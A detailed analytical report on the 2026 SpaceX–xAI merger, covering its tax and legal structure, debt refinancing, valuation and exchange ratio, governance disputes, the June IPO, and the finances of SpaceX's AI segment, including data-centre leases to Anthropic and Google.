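The cash payments to employees were a problem for the first two structures. In an exchange of shares, xAI could pay departing shareholders with its own money, but SpaceX could not reimburse it. If the tax authorities decided that SpaceX had in effect paid even one employee, the deal would no longer qualify. In a single triangular merger, even payments from xAI's own funds could have left it without "nearly all its property", which usually means at least 90% of net assets and 70% of gross assets. A company with heavy debts has few net assets, so the payments could take it below the 90% threshold.

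TaxProf Blog correctly judged the third structure to be the best fit. The agreement states that the companies intend the two mergers to count as a single transaction under Revenue Ruling 2001-46, the tax ruling that this structure depends on.

The change from a corporation to an LLC in the glossary of SpaceX's amended S-1 is further evidence of this. That change alone could also mean that the corporation had converted itself into an LLC. But the merger agreement, which SpaceX attached to the S-1 as an exhibit, shows that the LLC is a different company, which had a different name for its first 12 days.

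In February, Nevada records obtained by CNBC already listed SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. LLCs have managing members and corporations do not, so the second merger had evidently gone through.

### The effect on tax

The structure let xAI's shareholders postpone tax on their gains. Suppose an early investor paid $10 for an xAI share and exchanged it for SpaceX stock worth $75. In a taxable deal, the investor would owe tax on the $65 gain for 2026, despite receiving no cash. In a tax-free reorganisation, the investor owes nothing until they sell the SpaceX stock, and then pays tax on the whole gain over the original $10. Employees who chose cash could not postpone the tax this way.

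The second merger makes the looser rules available. Because it immediately followed the first and was part of the same plan, tax law treats the two as if X.AI Holdings Corp. had merged directly into SpaceX, though company law does not. A direct merger would have passed all of the holding company's debts and legal claims to SpaceX. With the LLC in between, SpaceX could get the tax treatment of a direct merger without taking on those liabilities.

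X.AI Holdings LLC is a separate company from SpaceX in a lawsuit, but for federal income tax an LLC with one owner normally counts as part of that owner.

This may have benefited SpaceX as well as xAI's shareholders. TaxProf Blog suggested that one reason for the deal was the chance to set xAI's future losses against SpaceX's future profits. Tax law restricts the use of losses from before the merger if a company changes hands, but Musk reportedly owned more than half of both businesses, so xAI may not have changed hands for this purpose.

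The agreement states the companies' intended tax treatment and requires them to report the deal that way. The Internal Revenue Service could still challenge that treatment, but a challenge seems unlikely to succeed because start-ups often use this form of merger and SpaceX paid mostly in shares.

### The effect on debt

xAI brought about $17.5 billion of bonds and loans with it. ThePrint's *Elon Musk’s X and xAI to repay $17.5 billion debt in full* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, traced $12.5 billion to Musk's purchase of Twitter and $5 billion to xAI's borrowing in June 2025.

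Two subsidiaries of the merged company owed this money. X Corp. had borrowed the Twitter debt. According to Octus' *SpaceX lines up $20B Goldman Sachs-led bridge loan*, some of it carried a fixed rate of 9.5% and some a floating rate of 6.5 to 6.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing. X.AI LLC had borrowed the rest of the money, including $3 billion of five-year bonds at 12.5%. Lenders charge rates this high when they see a real risk of default.

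Loan contracts often let lenders demand early repayment if the borrower comes under new control. The people who spoke to Reuters in February said the multi-step structure had avoided this. But Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that lenders might not have been able to demand early repayment anyway. The contracts exempted "permitted holders", a group that included Musk and his affiliates, and SpaceX presumably counted as an affiliate.

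Woodruff's explanation is better. Change-of-control clauses generally depend on who ultimately controls the borrower, and Musk did both before and after the deal, however many companies stood in between. The structure did leave X Corp. and X.AI LLC owing the same debts under the same contracts as before.

The price of xAI's 12.5% bonds rose as investors learned of the deal:

| When | Price per dollar of debt |
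|---|---|
| Before news of the merger | 107 cents |
| After Reuters first reported the talks | 111 cents |
| 4 February, two days after the deal closed | 113.5 cents |
| 2 March, as news of early repayment spread | About 117 cents |

The rise from 107 to 113.5 cents on the dollar added about $195 million to the market value of the $3 billion bond issue. The bondholders had gained no legal claim on SpaceX, but they presumably expected that SpaceX would not let its new subsidiary default, or that it would pay them off early at a premium.

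### The effect on legal liability

Under Nevada law, the company that survives a merger takes over the debts and pending lawsuits of the one that disappears. X.AI Holdings LLC therefore inherited whatever X.AI Holdings Corp. owed, while X Corp. and X.AI LLC kept their own liabilities. None of these liabilities automatically passed to SpaceX.

The structure does not protect SpaceX from every legal liability from xAI, because the usual exceptions for guarantees and the parent's own wrongdoing still apply. Reuters overstated the protection in February when it reported that SpaceX was shielded from any such liability. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer it quoted, said only that a target's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. SpaceX also took over xAI's stock plans directly in the merger agreement, so SpaceX owes xAI's staff the shares they were promised.

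Keeping X.AI LLC as a separate subsidiary caps how much SpaceX's shareholders can lose on xAI, but they can still lose money. If a court ordered X.AI LLC to pay $1 billion, the subsidiary would be worth about $1 billion less to SpaceX. In principle, SpaceX could let the subsidiary fail, and the creditors could not claim SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

### Whether the bridge loan weakened the separation

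SpaceX avoided a forced repayment in February and then arranged to repay voluntarily. On 2 March, a month after the merger, it signed the *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026) with a group of banks for a $20 billion loan. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company uses until it can raise longer-term money. The stated purpose of this one was to refinance the debts of X and xAI.

SpaceX's $20 billion loan refinanced five debts owed by X and xAI. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) attributes two of them to X and three to xAI, but the loan agreement lists three for X and two for xAI.

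SpaceX used the bridge loan to reduce interest costs. The loan had an effective interest rate of 4.58% at the end of March and cut the annual interest bill roughly in half, to about $900 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. Repaying xAI's bonds early at the planned price of 117 cents on the dollar meant a premium of $510 million, which the lower interest would recover in about seven months.

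The loan was $2.5 billion larger than the debts Bloomberg had counted. The bond premium explains part of the gap. Some of the rest may be SpaceX's own debts, since *SpaceX $20 billion bridge facility*, a notice from the banks' law firm, Davis Polk, describes the loan as refinancing debts of both SpaceX and its subsidiaries.

This debt stayed separate from SpaceX for only a month. In February, an unpaid lender to X Corp. or X.AI LLC could ordinarily pursue only the borrower and any company that had guaranteed the loan. From March, SpaceX itself owed the banks, so its income from rockets and Starlink backed money that Musk had originally borrowed to buy Twitter. Reuters reported that SpaceX's total debt on 2 March was $20.07 billion, so almost all of it was the bridge loan.

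The agreement allowed SpaceX to draw the money in up to two instalments. The first had no guarantors, but if SpaceX drew a second, X Corp., X.AI LLC and a Wyoming company called CTC Property LLC would have to guarantee the loan. The banks could then have pursued these companies, which were part of the AI unit, if SpaceX failed to pay. The agreement also limited how much SpaceX's subsidiaries could borrow for themselves.

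Repaying the AI unit's bank debt with the bridge loan did not make SpaceX responsible for the unit's other liabilities, such as fines or damages. People with claims against X.AI LLC may have benefited, because its old lenders had a first claim on its assets, whereas the bridge loan seems to have had no collateral. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* records the first claim for one of the old loans.

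SpaceX's agreement with its banks also lets it put AI chips, and the debt that pays for them, into special subsidiaries that do not have to guarantee the bridge loan.

SpaceX (2026) announced on 23 June that it would sell $25 billion of longer-term notes, at interest rates from 5.35% to 6.65%, and use the proceeds to repay the bridge loan in full. The notes are SpaceX's own unsecured debt, and the last of them fall due in 2056. SpaceX has therefore taken on some of the cost of buying Twitter in 2022 and may still be paying it in 2056.

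### Two chains of names

The AI unit's legal history is easier to follow as separate histories of the holding company and the operating company, which offers Grok and signs contracts with customers.

| Date | Holding company | Operating company |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | None yet | Musk registers X.AI Corp. |
| 28 March 2025 | X.AI Holdings Corp. becomes the parent of xAI and X | |
| 30 June 2025 | | X.AI LLC borrows money, with X.AI Corp. as its parent |
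| 2 February 2026 | X.AI Holdings Corp. ends, and X.AI Holdings LLC replaces it | |
| 12 May 2026 | | X.AI LLC appears in the business terms of service |
| 1 June 2026 | X.AI Holdings LLC appears in SpaceX's amended S-1 | |
| 22 June 2026 | | X.AI LLC applies for the STARMIND trademark |
| 4 October 2026 | | SpaceXAI LLC applies for the SPACEXSI trademark |
| 27 October 2026 | | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC appears in the terms of service |

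The first change among the four names in the right-hand column involves two companies and is not a simple renaming. A loan contract of June 2025 lists X.AI Corp. as the parent and X.AI LLC as the borrower, and Davis Polk describes X.AI LLC as wholly owned by X.AI Corp. Even the parent may not be the company that Musk registered in 2023, because a group can reorganise itself by turning an old corporation into an LLC and giving the old name to a new parent.

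The later steps look much more like renamings. Customers' contracts were with X.AI LLC in May and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC in October, and SpaceXAI LLC filed a trademark application in between. If these are all one company, it became SpaceXAI LLC between 22 June and 4 October, and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC within the next 23 days. The dates don't prove that they are one company, since a group can also move contracts between subsidiaries. Nevada's register would settle the question, because a company keeps its identification number when it changes its name.

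The difference matters to anyone with an old contract, because a company that changes its name is still bound by what it signed. A customer who accepted X.AI LLC's terms in May would not need a new agreement. If the business had moved to another company, the customer would have to find out whether the contract had moved too.

The holding company had less reason to change its name to match the brand, because it sells nothing to the public. X Corp. still used its own name in the March bridge loan agreement.

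### Whether xAI was "dissolved"

In company law, dissolution means that the owners decide to close the company, which then pays its creditors and gives the owners whatever is left. A merger also ends a company, but the surviving company takes over its property and debts, so there is nothing to wind up. Changing a company's name does not end the company.

X.AI Holdings Corp. had already ceased to exist through a merger three months before Musk wrote on 6 May that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company". X.AI LLC, the company that customers dealt with, still existed in June, when it applied for a trademark, and it probably still exists as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The fate of X.AI Corp. is less clear. Its absence from the planned guarantors of the bridge loan is weak evidence that it had closed, because banks mainly want guarantees from companies with substantial assets.

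Musk's statement makes more sense as a description of how he planned to run the business. In February, Reuters had reported that the structure would let xAI operate independently. A parent company can end that independence by combining the subsidiary's staff, budget and management with its own, without closing the company that holds the contracts.

SpaceX has a strong reason to keep the operating company separate. If SpaceX merged the company into itself, it would take on every claim against the company and lose the protection that the February structure preserved.

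Running the two businesses as one carries a smaller legal risk. Nevada courts can hold an owner responsible for an LLC's debts if the owner controls it so completely that the two are inseparable, and treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote manifest injustice. This test is hard to meet, and Musk's post alone would not meet it. But someone trying to make SpaceX pay for what xAI did could cite the post as evidence that SpaceX did not regard xAI as a separate company.

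## What the $1.25 trillion valuation measures

The $1.25 trillion figure is the sum of the valuations of SpaceX and xAI that Musk's two companies agreed with each other in February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, but SpaceX paid almost entirely in new shares, so neither amount was paid in cash. For most shareholders, the important number was each side's share of the combined company.

### The two valuations

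The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Employees learned the combined figure from a memo.

SpaceX's previous valuation was $800 billion, set in a sale of insiders' shares in December 2025, so the merger raised its valuation by 25% in about two months. The $800 billion figure comes from a Reuters fact sheet reposted by World Auto Forum, which also gives $230 billion for xAI in November. *All in the Family* (Davis, 2026), a presentation from the valuation firm Mercer Capital, shows that xAI raised $20 billion in January at a valuation of $230 billion before the investment and $250 billion after it. The merger used the $250 billion figure, so it did not increase xAI's valuation.

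As a rough check on the terms, xAI's shareholders would have received about 24% of the combined company at the earlier prices of $800 billion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. They got 20% because the deal raised SpaceX's valuation and kept xAI's the same. Anyone who thinks SpaceX overpaid therefore has to argue that xAI was already overpriced in January.

The expected merger may have raised the price of xAI's January funding round. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Tesla, which Musk also runs, put $2 billion into the round. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, invested $3 billion just before the merger, and TaxProf Blog raised the possibility that it anticipated the deal. An investor who expects to swap xAI shares for SpaceX shares might pay more than xAI alone is worth. But Tesla and Humain supplied at most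 a quarter of the round's $20 billion.

### The exchange ratio

An exchange ratio is the number of the buyer's shares that a shareholder receives for each share in the company being bought. On the day of the deal, Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, reported that each xAI share would become 0.1433 SpaceX shares. The ratio follows from the two share prices in SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*:

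$75.46 (one xAI share) ÷ $526.59 (one SpaceX share) = 0.1433

Gerut's report on the deal mistakenly gave $526.59 as xAI's share price. At that price, xAI would have been worth about $1.7 trillion, more than the combined company.

On 4 May 2026 SpaceX split its stock five for one, according to its amended S-1. Each share became five, each worth a fifth as much. The table tracks a holding of 1,000 xAI shares through the merger, the split and the June share sale.

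| Moment | Holding | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the merger | 1,000 xAI shares | $75.46 | $75,460 |
| After the merger, 2 February | 143.3 SpaceX shares | $526.59 | $75,460 |
| After the split, at the merger valuation | 716.5 SpaceX shares | $105.32 | $75,460 |
| At the offer price in June | 716.5 SpaceX shares | $135 | About $96,700 |

Adjusted for the split, the holding had gained 28%. Without the adjustment, the change in share price from $526.59 to $135 looks like a loss of about three quarters. An xAI employee who took the cash option for 1,000 shares would have missed a paper gain of about $21,300.

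Only the exchange ratio mattered to people who took shares. If the companies had agreed on $500 billion for SpaceX and $125 billion for xAI, the combined valuation would have been $625 billion, but the ratio would still have been 0.1433 and xAI's shareholders would still have owned a fifth of the combined company. The dollar amounts mattered to employees who chose cash, and they probably influenced what investors expected to pay in the coming share sale.

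The ratio also mattered much less to investors who held both companies. Someone with 1% of each ends up with 1% of the combination whatever the ratio. Davis lists Fidelity and Andreessen Horowitz as investors in both, so they had some protection against a bad ratio. He lists Google only as a SpaceX investor, so it would have had no xAI gain to offset its loss if SpaceX overpaid.

Musk owned more than half of each company, so he could gain from a skewed exchange ratio only to the extent that his percentage stakes in the two differed. This weakens the suspicion that he set the ratio to enrich himself, but he had other reasons to want the deal, including xAI's debts and need for cash.

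### Price compared with revenue

SpaceX's restated accounts can be used to compare each company's valuation in the deal with its 2025 sales, with the AI segment as a proxy for xAI.

| | Valuation | Share of valuation | 2025 revenue | Share of revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $250 billion | 20% | $3.2 billion | 17% | 78 |
| SpaceX without xAI | $1 trillion | 80% | $15.5 billion | 83% | 65 |
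| Combined | $1.25 trillion | 100% | $18.7 billion | 100% | 67 |

By this measure xAI was about a fifth more expensive than SpaceX. The gap isn't large, and faster expected growth could justify it.

xAI looks much worse when the two companies are compared on earnings. Davis uses EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of equipment and other long-lived assets. In 2025, SpaceX without xAI had EBITDA of about $6.7 billion, while xAI had a loss of about $1.7 billion on the same measure. Both companies were expensive, but only SpaceX's valuation could be expressed as a multiple of earnings. Bloomberg also described xAI's revenue as scant and said that much of it came from Musk's other businesses, so even the $3.2 billion may partly reflect prices that weren't negotiated with independent buyers.

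Both multiples are extreme by ordinary standards. By Davis' figures, Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 valued it at 9.3 times its revenue, debts included, and he had tried to get out of paying even that. Twitter's successor, X, was now part of a company priced at 78 times revenue. At such multiples, nearly all of the price depends on businesses that did not yet exist or were still small, rather than on last year's sales.

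### Musk on both sides

A market price comes from a buyer who wants to pay less and a seller who wants to get more. The merger price did not come about this way, and neither did the price of X in 2025.

Musk held about 85% of the votes, according to SpaceX's prospectus (as reported in Garfinkle and Oreskovic, 2026, *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*), but owned only about half of the company's value. The difference comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public can buy carry one. Davis calculates that Musk owned about 94% of the Class B shares. If his voting power was similar in February, he could have carried SpaceX's shareholder vote on his own.

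Outside investors in xAI had more protection than those in SpaceX, because xAI's preferred shareholders had their own vote and dissenters could demand cash. SpaceX's outside investors seem to have had no separate vote, although they were the ones who stood to lose if xAI was overpriced.

Companies with conflicts like this often ask an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a written judgement that the price is fair to shareholders. TaxProf Blog reported that the $1 trillion and $250 billion valuations were made without one, and that the companies did not consult all their investors. A fairness opinion requires someone outside the company to write down how they reached the number, though it is far from proof that the price is fair, since the company pays the bank.

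The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about the legal liability of directors and officers, called the deal a "fiduciary stress test", meaning a test of directors' duties to shareholders. It cited the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who wrote that a merger between two publicly held Musk companies would ordinarily involve a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, fairness opinions, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure, and that someone would probably sue anyway. Musk avoided most of this by merging the companies while both were private. In the blog's view, the timing only postponed scrutiny until the share sale.

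State law also affects how easily a shareholder could challenge the price. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, courts often apply a test called entire fairness when a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. They examine both how the parties reached the deal and what they paid. xAI was a Nevada company. Nevada law presumes that directors acted properly, and generally holds them personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A shareholder who could show only that the price was too high would have a weak case there. SpaceX is registered in Texas, which The D&O Diary also describes as friendly to companies.

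A flawed process can still produce a fair price. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk chaired, and Tesla shareholders sued. The Delaware court criticised Musk's involvement in the negotiations but ruled in 2022 that the price was fair, and a higher court agreed the next year, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis website. This is the best precedent for SpaceX's defenders, but its support is limited because the higher court relied partly on Tesla's independent advisers and on evidence of real bargaining.

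Most of the investors who objected publicly were worried about Musk's control after the share sale rather than the merger price. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, wrote to SpaceX on 9 June. It pointed out that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share existed, and that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice in the governance of the Company" (CII, 2026).

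In January 2026 SpaceX granted Musk 1.3 billion shares. He can keep them only if he meets goals such as a Mars colony of one million people, but he can already vote them. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticised this arrangement, telling The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, that Musk had found a way to "hack the normal rules of corporate organization".

SpaceX disclosed Musk's control on the cover of its prospectus, which partly answers these critics, because anyone who read it knew about his control before buying shares. Davis expected the market to accept the arrangement because of Musk's record, and it did. But investors who already held SpaceX shares in February had not chosen the merger in the way that people who bought in June chose to accept his control. Shareholders who object to a later deal will also find it hard to sue, because they need at least 3%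 of SpaceX's stock, worth about $53 billion at the June offer price, to bring a claim on the company's behalf.

### Why the $250 billion is missing from the accounts

Under US accounting rules, a company that buys a business from unrelated owners must record what it bought at current value. If the price exceeds the value of everything it can identify, such as buildings, chips and patents, the buyer records the excess as an asset called goodwill. It must then check goodwill for impairment, a fall in value below the amount in the accounts, and report any loss.

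When the companies are under common control, the buyer instead copies the old book values into its own accounts and records no new goodwill. From the controlling owner's point of view, the deal is a transfer rather than a sale. The rule also prevents owners from choosing the value recorded in the accounts by selling a business to themselves.

Suppose an unrelated buyer pays $250 billion for a business with net assets of $30 billion on its books. The buyer records $250 billion of net assets, perhaps mostly goodwill. If the business later turns out to be worth $200 billion, the buyer may have to report a loss of about $50 billion. If the two companies had been under common control, the buyer would have recorded $30 billion, and the same fall in value would not have appeared in its accounts.

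So SpaceX's balance sheet is not evidence for or against xAI's $250 billion valuation. The accounting treatment spared SpaceX a fresh valuation of either business, as Development Corporate's business blog article *The Common Control Troika* points out. The article also argues that the treatment was convenient for Musk, because buying X from an outsider would have forced SpaceX to take a massive write-down on the $44 billion he paid for Twitter. This seems wrong, because an outside buyer would have recorded X at whatever it paid, and the seller would have borne the loss since 2022.

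SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, raised the impairment question with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 16 June, four days after the share sale. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), its letter made three complaints about SpaceX's S-1:

- It did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March.
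- It did not mention Musk's post in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".
- It did not discuss whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment after these events.

The SEC declined to comment, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. The S-1 did warn in general terms of "changes in personnel" and reorganisation in the AI business. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, so it was not neutral, but anyone can check whether the filing mentions the departures.

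The complaint about disclosure is stronger than the one about impairment. An investor would want to know that most of the founders had gone, whatever the accounting rules required. Impairment is harder to show because common-control accounting compares xAI's assets with their old, lower book values rather than with $250 billion. Losing researchers doesn't make a data centre less valuable to a customer who wants to rent it. Any goodwill that remained from Musk's purchase of Twitter would be more likely to be impaired, but the founders of xAI had little to do with that.

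SEC staff examined the S-1 closely. Their first letter contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 share sales, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026). The SEC released the correspondence in July. One subject was how many years SpaceX expects its equipment to last. A shorter expected life for AI chips affects the accounts in a similar way to impairment, because it reduces the chips' book value sooner.

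### The share sale and the market value since

SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June, raising $75 billion at $135 a share in what was then the largest initial public offering in history. The previous record holder, the oil company Saudi Aramco, raised $26 billion in 2019, according to Garfinkle and Oreskovic.

SpaceX shares opened 11% above their $135 offer price, which valued the company at $1.96 trillion (WTOP News, *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire*, 2026). That implies a value of about $1.77 trillion at the offer price. The shares closed the day at about $161 (The Straits Times, *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut*, 2026) and rose another 20% on the next trading day (The Straits Times, *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading*, 2026). They later passed $225, then fell below the offer price by early August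 (Brown, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*, 2026). On 7 December, El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026) put the company's value at $1.9 trillion.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger | $105.32 | $1.25 trillion |
| 12 June, offer price | $135 | About $1.77 trillion |
| 12 June, opening price | About $150 | $1.96 trillion |
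| 12 June, close | About $161 | Over $2 trillion |
| 15 June | About $193 | Over $2.5 trillion |
| By 5 August | Below $135 | Below about $1.77 trillion |
| 7 December | | About $1.9 trillion |

Some reports seem to date SpaceX's rise above US$2.5 trillion one trading day too early. AsiaOne's *SpaceX surges past $2.5 trillion in Nasdaq debut, closes in on Amazon* (2026) gives the first day's value in Singapore dollars in its headline and converts it to just over US$2 trillion in the text.

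Between the merger and the share sale, SpaceX's total value rose by about 42%, but its share price rose by only 28%. A company's total value also rises when it issues shares, as SpaceX did to raise the $75 billion, so the share price is a better measure of how existing investors fared.

### What the market price says about February

The June sale is decent evidence that $1.25 trillion was not far too high for the combined company. Public investors, who were free to refuse, paid $135 a share, 28% more than the merger had assumed four months earlier. Unlike Musk in February, they were risking their own money and buying from a seller who wanted a high price.

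They were also bidding for very few shares. SpaceX sold only about 4% of the company, and most earlier shareholders had agreed not to sell for a time. Brown reported that the end of one such restriction, on 6 August, could more than quadruple the number of shares available for trading. When so few shares are available, a small group of enthusiasts can set the price for everyone, and funds that track a stock index may have to buy at whatever price that is. The share price fell from above $225 to below $135 within two months, which shows how unsettled the market valuation was.

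Even a steady price could not show whether the merger was fair, because fairness depends on how much of the value each side brought, and investors can buy only the combined company. Suppose that in February SpaceX was worth the agreed $1 trillion but xAI was worth only $100 billion. The combined company would have been worth $1.1 trillion, and xAI's shareholders would have received a fifth of it, or $220 billion. SpaceX's earlier shareholders would have lost $120 billion to them.

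If the combined company then gained 28% in value, those SpaceX shareholders would own about $1.13 trillion of it. That is more than they had in February, so they might not complain, even though fair terms would have given them more.

Later prices also reflect news that came out after the merger. In May SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or $15 billion a year, more than four times the AI segment's revenue in 2025. Much of that capacity came from data centres that xAI had already built, so xAI may have been worth more in February than its sales suggested. AI revenue had grown much more by the third quarter, but Gerut attributes part of this growth to Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX bought after the merger. SpaceX paid for Cursor separately, so that part of the growth cannot justify the price it paid for xAI.

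## SpaceX's AI unit: products, people, income and spending

In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment cost about three dollars to run for every dollar it earned. By the third quarter of 2026 it was probably making a small operating profit, mainly because SpaceX had started renting out its data centres. The customers include Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok.

### What the AI division includes

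People usually use "SpaceX's AI division" to mean the AI segment when quoting financial results, and the makers of Grok when discussing products or staff. The segment is broader because it also includes X and, since August 2026, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

| Business | In the AI segment? | Public name | Company behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Yes | Grok, from xAI, then SpaceXAI, now SpaceXSI | X.AI LLC in May 2026, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC in October |
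| X | Yes | X | X Corp. |
| Cursor | Yes, since 14 August 2026 | Cursor until the start of December 2026, now Grok Build | Anysphere, which SpaceX bought |

The purchase of Cursor makes the segment's recent growth harder to interpret. SpaceX's restated accounts include xAI and X for earlier years, but they include Cursor's sales only from the date of purchase, because SpaceX bought it from unrelated owners. According to EconoTimes, the segment's revenue rose from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.56 billion a year later. Only the later figure includes Cursor's sales, for a period of nearly seven weeks.

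### Revenue, losses and capital spending

The AI segment's operating loss rose from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, according to the financial news service Benzinga, which cited SpaceX's fact sheet for investors. The segment's capital spending in 2025 was $12.7 billion, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who tabulated the S-1's figures on his blog. SpaceX spent $8 billion that year on rockets and Starlink combined.

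The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from the second-quarter results that SpaceX (2026) published in August, and most of the third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion | $7.72 billion |
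| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | $15.83 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Small profit (estimate) | $16.44 billion |

Two rough calculations support the estimate in the last row. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, as Gerut reported, and the Starlink segment earned $2.37 billion of it. That leaves about $420 million for rockets and AI together. The rocket segment had revenue of $1.77 billion. If its costs stayed near the second quarter's $1.5 billion, it earned about $270 million, which leaves about $150 million for the AI segment.

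The other calculation starts from the AI segment's costs, which rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier. The segment lost about $3.9 billion in the second half of 2025. If half of that loss came in the third quarter, the segment's costs were about $2.8 billion in that quarter and $7.4 billion a year later, which again leaves a profit of less than $200 million. Both estimates could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars, but a loss on the scale of earlier quarters is very unlikely.

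The segment can report an operating profit while spending more cash than it brings in. Capital spending buys long-lasting assets, such as buildings and chips, and a company spreads their cost over their expected life as depreciation. If SpaceX buys $16.4 billion of equipment and expects it to last five years, only about $3.3 billion counts as a cost each year. The segment's capital spending was $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and most of that has yet to be counted as a cost.

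SpaceX prefers to highlight adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation and the shares it gives to staff. On this measure the AI segment made $1.15 billion in the second quarter, compared with an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Depreciation of $1.89 billion accounts for most of the difference. Adjusted EBITDA is a fair guide to whether a data centre covers its running costs once it has been paid for. But chips wear out and go out of date, so leaving out their cost makes the business look much more profitable than it is.

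### Where the revenue comes from

SpaceX divides the segment's revenue into advertising, nearly all of it presumably on X, and "AI solutions and infrastructure". The second category includes subscriptions to Grok and X, data licences, and the rent that other companies pay for computing power.

| Quarter | Advertising | AI solutions and infrastructure | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $426 million | $311 million | 58% |
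| January to March 2026 | $343 million | $475 million | 42% |
| April to June 2026 | $367 million | $2,194 million | 14% |
| July to September 2026 | $538 million | $7,022 million | 7% |

In the spring of 2025, the "AI segment" got most of its revenue from advertising on X. Its growth since then includes revenue from new computing contracts, which isn't evidence of Grok's popularity. Those contracts brought in about $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves about $600 million for everything else in the second category, more than the $475 million the whole category earned in the first quarter. SpaceX reported that subscriptions to both Grok and X had grown, but did not give separate figures.

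Advertising revenue fell by 18% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, then rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. One good quarter is weak evidence of a recovery, especially because it included the last weeks of the football World Cup and the run-up to the US midterm elections.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic and Google

Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the first Colossus data centre, according to Engadget. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for computing capacity. At full price the two contracts would bring in about $26 billion a year, eight times the AI segment's revenue in 2025. Google also competes with SpaceX and owns shares in it.

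Much of this money is not guaranteed. Anthropic's rent would total about $45 billion over three years, but SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in "contracted sales" from all the computing agreements it had signed by the end of June. That figure covers only the period in which neither side can cancel, according to a note in the results. At least two thirds of Anthropic's $45 billion therefore depends on both companies choosing to continue.

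The right to cancel could also help SpaceX, which might want the first Colossus back before 2029 if Grok needed more computing power or another customer offered a higher price. But SpaceX has already paid for the buildings and chips, so an early end to the contract would probably hurt it more than Anthropic, unless computing power was still scarce.

One customer, identified only as "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) concluded that this was probably Anthropic. That share is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the $1.6 billion that the new computing contracts brought in, which is consistent with the customer being Anthropic. The amount is well below two full months of Anthropic's rent, so Anthropic probably paid less at first or started paying partway through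 the quarter.

At the full rate, Anthropic's rent for the third quarter would have been $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue, and Google's would have been $2.76 billion. That would have left only about $500 million from subscriptions, data licences and Cursor, less than the segment earned from such sales in the spring without Cursor. So Google was probably not yet paying the full rate for the whole quarter, and its rent may add more to revenue in the fourth quarter.

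The AI segment roughly breaks even and depends on one customer, Anthropic, for half its revenue. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would save some electricity and staff time, but the depreciation on the chips would continue. The segment could go back to losing billions of dollars a quarter until SpaceX found another tenant.

The leases' implications for Grok are harder to judge. A chip that runs Anthropic's models cannot train Grok at the same time, but an AI developer with a lot of spare capacity may have fewer users than it planned for. SpaceX's accounts give some support to the idea that computers moved from Grok to paying customers. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the segment's research spending fell by $201 million, while the direct cost of serving customers rose by $650 million. Companies normally count computers that train their own models as research spending and computers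 they rent out as a direct cost of serving customers. Research staff also left early in the year, which could explain part of the fall in research spending.

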